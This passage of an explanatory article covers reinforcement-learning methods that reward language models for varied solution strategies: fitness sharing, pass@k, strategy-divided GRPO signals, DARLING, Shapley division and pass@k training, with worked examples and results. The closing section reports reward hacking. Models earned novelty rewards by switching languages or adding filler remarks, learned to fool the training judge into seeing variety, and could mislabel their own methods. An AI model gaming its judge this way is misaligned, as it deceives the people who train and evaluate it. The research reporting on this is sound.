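Sareni and Krähenbühl consider the distance setting the method's main flaw. Choosing it well requires knowing in advance how far apart the good solutions are. The algorithm treats different solutions as duplicates if the distance is too large, and trivial variations as new solutions if it is too small.

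*Searching for Diverse, Cooperative Populations with Genetic Algorithms* (Smith, Forrest and Perelson, 1993) describes a version called implicit fitness sharing, which needs no such setting. In its model of an immune system, candidate antibodies compete to match an antigen, and the best match in a random sample earns the reward. Antibodies that match the same antigen equally well win equally often, so they share its reward without anyone measuring how similar they are.

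### What pass@k measures

Developers often train language models on problems with known answers, such as contest mathematics. The model writes several attempts, a program called a verifier checks each final answer, and training makes the right attempts more likely. The usual measure of success is pass@1, the chance that a single attempt is right. Pass@*k* is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts is right. If each attempt at a problem is right with probability *p*, independently of the others, then

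pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ,

which is also the chance that at least one of *k* searchers visits a site.

Two models with the same pass@1 can differ greatly in pass@*k*. Suppose that half of all problems can be solved only with strategy A and the other half only with strategy B, and that the model can't tell which kind it has been given. The right strategy succeeds 80% of the time and the wrong one never does. A model that always uses A has a pass@1 of 40% and a pass@4 of only 50%, since it never solves the problems that need B. A model that picks a strategy at random for each attempt also has a pass@1 of 40%, but its pass@4 is 87%.

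Ordinary training can push a model towards the first pattern by reinforcing whichever strategy already works most often, but it doesn't always reduce pass@*k*. In *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), ordinary training of a small model raised pass@1 from 19% to 43% and pass@32 from 63% to 69%.

### Dividing the training signal by strategy

*Rewarding the Rare* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies the logic of fitness sharing to a model's attempts. The model makes eight attempts at each problem, and a larger judge model groups them by overall strategy. For *x*² − 5*x* + 6 = 0, for example, two attempts that use the quadratic formula belong together even if they set out the algebra differently, while one that factors the equation belongs in another group.

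Hu and colleagues start with GRPO, a standard training method. To compute a signal for each attempt, GRPO subtracts the average reward of the eight attempts from that attempt's reward, then divides the result by the standard deviation of the eight rewards. A positive signal makes the attempt more likely in future, and a negative one makes it less likely. Hu and colleagues then divide the signal by *f* raised to the power α, where *f* is the number of attempts in the same group. Setting α to 0 gives ordinary training, and setting it to 1 divides the signal equally within each group.

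Suppose five correct attempts share a strategy, one correct attempt uses a rare strategy, and two attempts are wrong. A right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, so the average is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each right attempt starts with a signal of 0.25/0.433 = +0.58, and each wrong one with −0.75/0.433 = −1.73. With α at 1, each of the five common solutions gets +0.12, while the rare one keeps +0.58, as much as the five common ones combined.

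### Right answers, wrong answers and lucky ones

Dividing a signal by a positive number can't change its sign, so a wrong attempt never gains by being unusual. In a betting pool, the split can reward an unlikely guess, but here the verifier already has the answer and the rule rewards unusual routes to it, so even a problem with a single right answer gives the model many routes to find.

However, the verifier checks only the final answer. If an attempt reaches the right number through faulty reasoning, the judge may well put it in its own group. The attempt would then keep its full +0.58, five times the signal that each sound but common solution receives.

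Hu and colleagues' judge also groups the wrong attempts. If the two wrong attempts share a strategy, each one's penalty falls from −1.73 to −0.87, but if they use different strategies, both keep the full penalty. The rule therefore penalizes an original failure more than a repeated one, which works against exploration. If the wrong attempts belong to the same group as the five common solutions, the group has seven members and each penalty shrinks to −0.25.

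The division also unbalances reward and punishment. Ordinary signals add up to zero across the eight attempts. With α at 1, the right attempts in the example total +1.15, while the wrong ones total −3.46 if they use different strategies and −1.73 if they share one. Training then mostly discourages what the model just wrote, which may make texts it didn't write more likely. This could help explain why, as Hu and colleagues also found, the model's word choices stayed more random than under ordinary training. A comparison run with attempts grouped at random would show how much of the benefit comes from the strategies themselves.

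Applying the division only to correct attempts would avoid the discount for shared mistakes.

### Results

Hu and colleagues summarize performance by the area under the pass@*k* curve, which is roughly the average of pass@*k* over all values of *k* up to a limit. The table shows some of their results. AIME is an American mathematics contest, and HLE is the mathematics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions.

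| Model and test | Largest *k* | Before training | Ordinary training | Divided by strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, AIME | 64 | 0.131 | 0.116 | 0.160 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HLE | 64 | 0.112 | 0.112 | 0.138 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HLE | 256 | 0.291 | 0.273 | 0.291 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, physics | 64 | 0.212 | 0.228 | 0.236 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, medicine | 64 | 0.555 | 0.560 | 0.564 |
| OLMo-3-7B, HLE | 128 | 0.230 | 0.221 | 0.230 |
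| Qwen3-8B, HLE | 64 | 0.200 | 0.190 | 0.217 |

The clearest gain is on AIME, where ordinary training made the model worse and the new method improved it. But the test includes only 60 AIME problems, from two years of the exam, so the gain over the untrained model averages fewer than two problems. In medicine the method barely improved on ordinary training, and in two of the HLE comparisons it only restored the model's original score. On Qwen3-8B, Hu and colleagues also compared it with two other methods meant to preserve variety, and it beat the better one by 0.012 on HLE and 0.004 in physics.

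They also checked whether the model had learned more strategies. For 20 difficult AIME problems, they collected solutions written by people, grouped them by method, and counted how many of these methods appeared among the model's correct answers in 32 attempts. The trained model found more methods than the untrained one on four problems and the same number on the other 16. On one geometry problem, it found all five human methods, up from two before training. The comparison doesn't include a model with ordinary training, so it can't show how much the division by strategy contributed.

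### Other ways to reward a set of attempts

*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) had earlier proposed DARLING, a method that multiplies an attempt's reward by the share of the other attempts that differ from it, according to a trained classifier. This reduces rewards less than an equal split does when there are few duplicates. If two of eight attempts match, each keeps 6/7 of its reward instead of half. But if all eight match, none earns anything.

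DARLING applies this factor before it compares attempts with the average, which can make the signal for a correct attempt negative. If all eight attempts are right and seven share a strategy, those seven earn 1/7 each and the eighth earns 1. The average is 0.25, which is more than 1/7, so training makes the common strategy less likely. Under Hu and colleagues' rule, eight right attempts all have a signal of zero, which stays zero when divided by the group size, so their method can't encourage variety on problems that the model always solves.

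Li and colleagues trained models with 4 billion and 14 billion parameters and tested them on four sets of contest problems. Compared with ordinary training, DARLING raised the smaller model's pass@1 by 3.5 percentage points and its pass@128 by 7.6 points. The larger model gained 1.9 points on pass@1 and 10.2 points on pass@128.

*Breaking Winner-Takes-All* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2026) leaves the total reward unchanged and divides it among the correct attempts by their Shapley values. Wrong attempts get nothing, and identical correct attempts split their joint value equally. This joint value grows slowly with each duplicate, so a common strategy still earns more in total than a rare one.

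Pass@*k* training needs no judge. *Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models* (Chen, Qin and colleagues, 2025) puts attempts into groups of *k* and rewards each group if any member is right. In the simplest version, every member receives the group's signal, so training can reinforce a wrong attempt that shares a group with a right one. Averaging over all possible groups removes this element of chance. *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (2026) restates the resulting formula, which gives the pass@*k* rows below.

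The table applies these rules to the earlier example, assuming that the wrong attempts use two further strategies. For the Shapley division, it also assumes that the rare solution has nothing in common with the others and that the method's strength setting is 1. The rows use different scales, so values can only be compared within a row.

| Training rule | Each of five common solutions | Rare solution | Each wrong attempt |
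|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | +0.58 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| Divided by strategy, α = 1 | +0.12 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| DARLING | +0.04 | +0.61 | −0.39 |
| Shapley division | +0.23 | +1.83 | −1.48 |
| Pass@2 training | +0.19 | +0.19 | −0.58 |
| Pass@4 training | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Pass@*k* training treats the rare solution the same as the common ones, but it changes the weight of each problem. When *p*, the model's chance of solving a problem, rises slightly, pass@*k* rises *k*(1 − *p*)ᵏ⁻¹ times as much. With *k* at 4, this factor is 0.06 for a problem the model solves 75% of the time and 2.7 for one it solves 12.5% of the time. In the example, any four of the eight attempts include at least two right ones, so the problem contributes nothing to pass@4 training. The model then learns mostly from problems that its usual strategy doesn't solve.

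*Pass@K Policy Optimization* (Walder and Karkhanis, 2025) uses a related rule that gives each attempt its difference reward within a set of *k* attempts, so a correct attempt earns credit only in sets where all the others are wrong, as under the exclusive reward.

That rule can teach a model to hedge. Suppose "yes" is the correct answer to 60% of a set of questions that look alike to the model. Always answering "yes" gives the highest pass@1, 60%, and a pass@2 of 60%. Answering "yes" only 60% of the time gives the highest pass@2, 76%, but lowers pass@1 to 52%. The model therefore learns to give the less likely answer 40% of the time, like the agents in a large betting pool, even though the verifier penalizes every wrong answer.

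Walder and Karkhanis found a smaller loss of pass@1 in practice. They trained Gemma 2 9B on mathematics problems with *k* set to 8 and compared it with a version trained for pass@1. The model trained with *k* = 8 had a higher pass@16 (48.4% compared with 42.6%) but a lower pass@1 (20.7% compared with 22.2%). Starting with a high *k* and lowering it during training improved both measures. Chen, Qin and colleagues, who started with models that had already been through ordinary training, report higher pass@*k* with no loss of pass@1. *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (2026) proves that pass@1 can fall when easy and hard problems pull the model's parameters in opposite directions.

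### Looking different to the judge

Any rule that rewards different strategies needs a way to recognize them, and a model may find it easier to exploit that measure than to learn a new method. Li and colleagues tried replacing their classifier with a count of four-word sequences that appeared in no other attempt. On mathematics problems, the model often earned this reward by writing in another language or adding remarks about how hard the problem was. The model's average pass@1 was 22.5%, below the 23.4% from ordinary training.

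A judge that compares strategies is harder to fool, but it has the same weakness as the distance setting in fitness sharing. In *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that a simply worded prompt made their judge count solutions as different when they used the same idea but differed in notation, formatting or checking steps. They then wrote a stricter prompt and tested the judge, GPT-5.2, on 80 new pairs of solutions. It agreed with human labels on 85% of the pairs, while two people agreed with each other on 80%.

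They then used a smaller judge, Qwen3.5-35B, to reward a 3-billion-parameter model as it trained. Each correct attempt earned a bonus of 1/*n* or 1/√*n*, where *n* was the number of correct attempts in its group. After training, both judges counted the distinct approaches in sets of 16 correct solutions.

| Training | Approaches seen by the training judge | Approaches seen by GPT-5.2 | Pass@1 | Pass@32 |
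|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.03 | 2.30 | 15.2% | 60.3% |
| Ordinary | 1.70 | 1.79 | 27.8% | 64.4% |
| Bonus of 1/*n* | 1.71 | 1.49 | 29.5% | 66.2% |
| Bonus of 1/√*n* | 1.66 | 1.43 | 29.7% | 65.0% |

GPT-5.2 counted fewer approaches after training with the bonus than after ordinary training. The training judge had been the stricter of the two before training, but it now counted more approaches than GPT-5.2. Lee and colleagues conclude that the model had learned to write solutions that only the training judge classified as different. The effect on that judge was limited, since even it found hardly more variety than after ordinary training. Their main conclusions held when they repeated the evaluation with Claude Sonnet 5 in place of GPT-5.2.

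A model that names its own strategy can fake variety even more easily, by mislabelling its answers. *LLMs as Adaptive Meta-Solvers* (2026) trains a model to write programs for optimization problems and label each with its method. The model could seek a variety bonus by putting a rare label, such as "heuristic search", on a program that actually uses an ordinary exact solver. The training therefore checks for mislabelled programs and gives them no variety bonus.

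In Lee and colleagues' experiment, the bonus raised pass@32 by up to 1.8 percentage points over ordinary training while the number of approaches fell. Those gains are real, because the verifier measures pass@*k* without the judge, but they can come from solving more problems with fewer methods. Pass@*k* therefore can't show whether a model has learned more strategies. The experiment isn't a direct test of Hu and colleagues' method, which divides the whole signal instead of adding a bonus. Hu and colleagues also used larger models and different judges.
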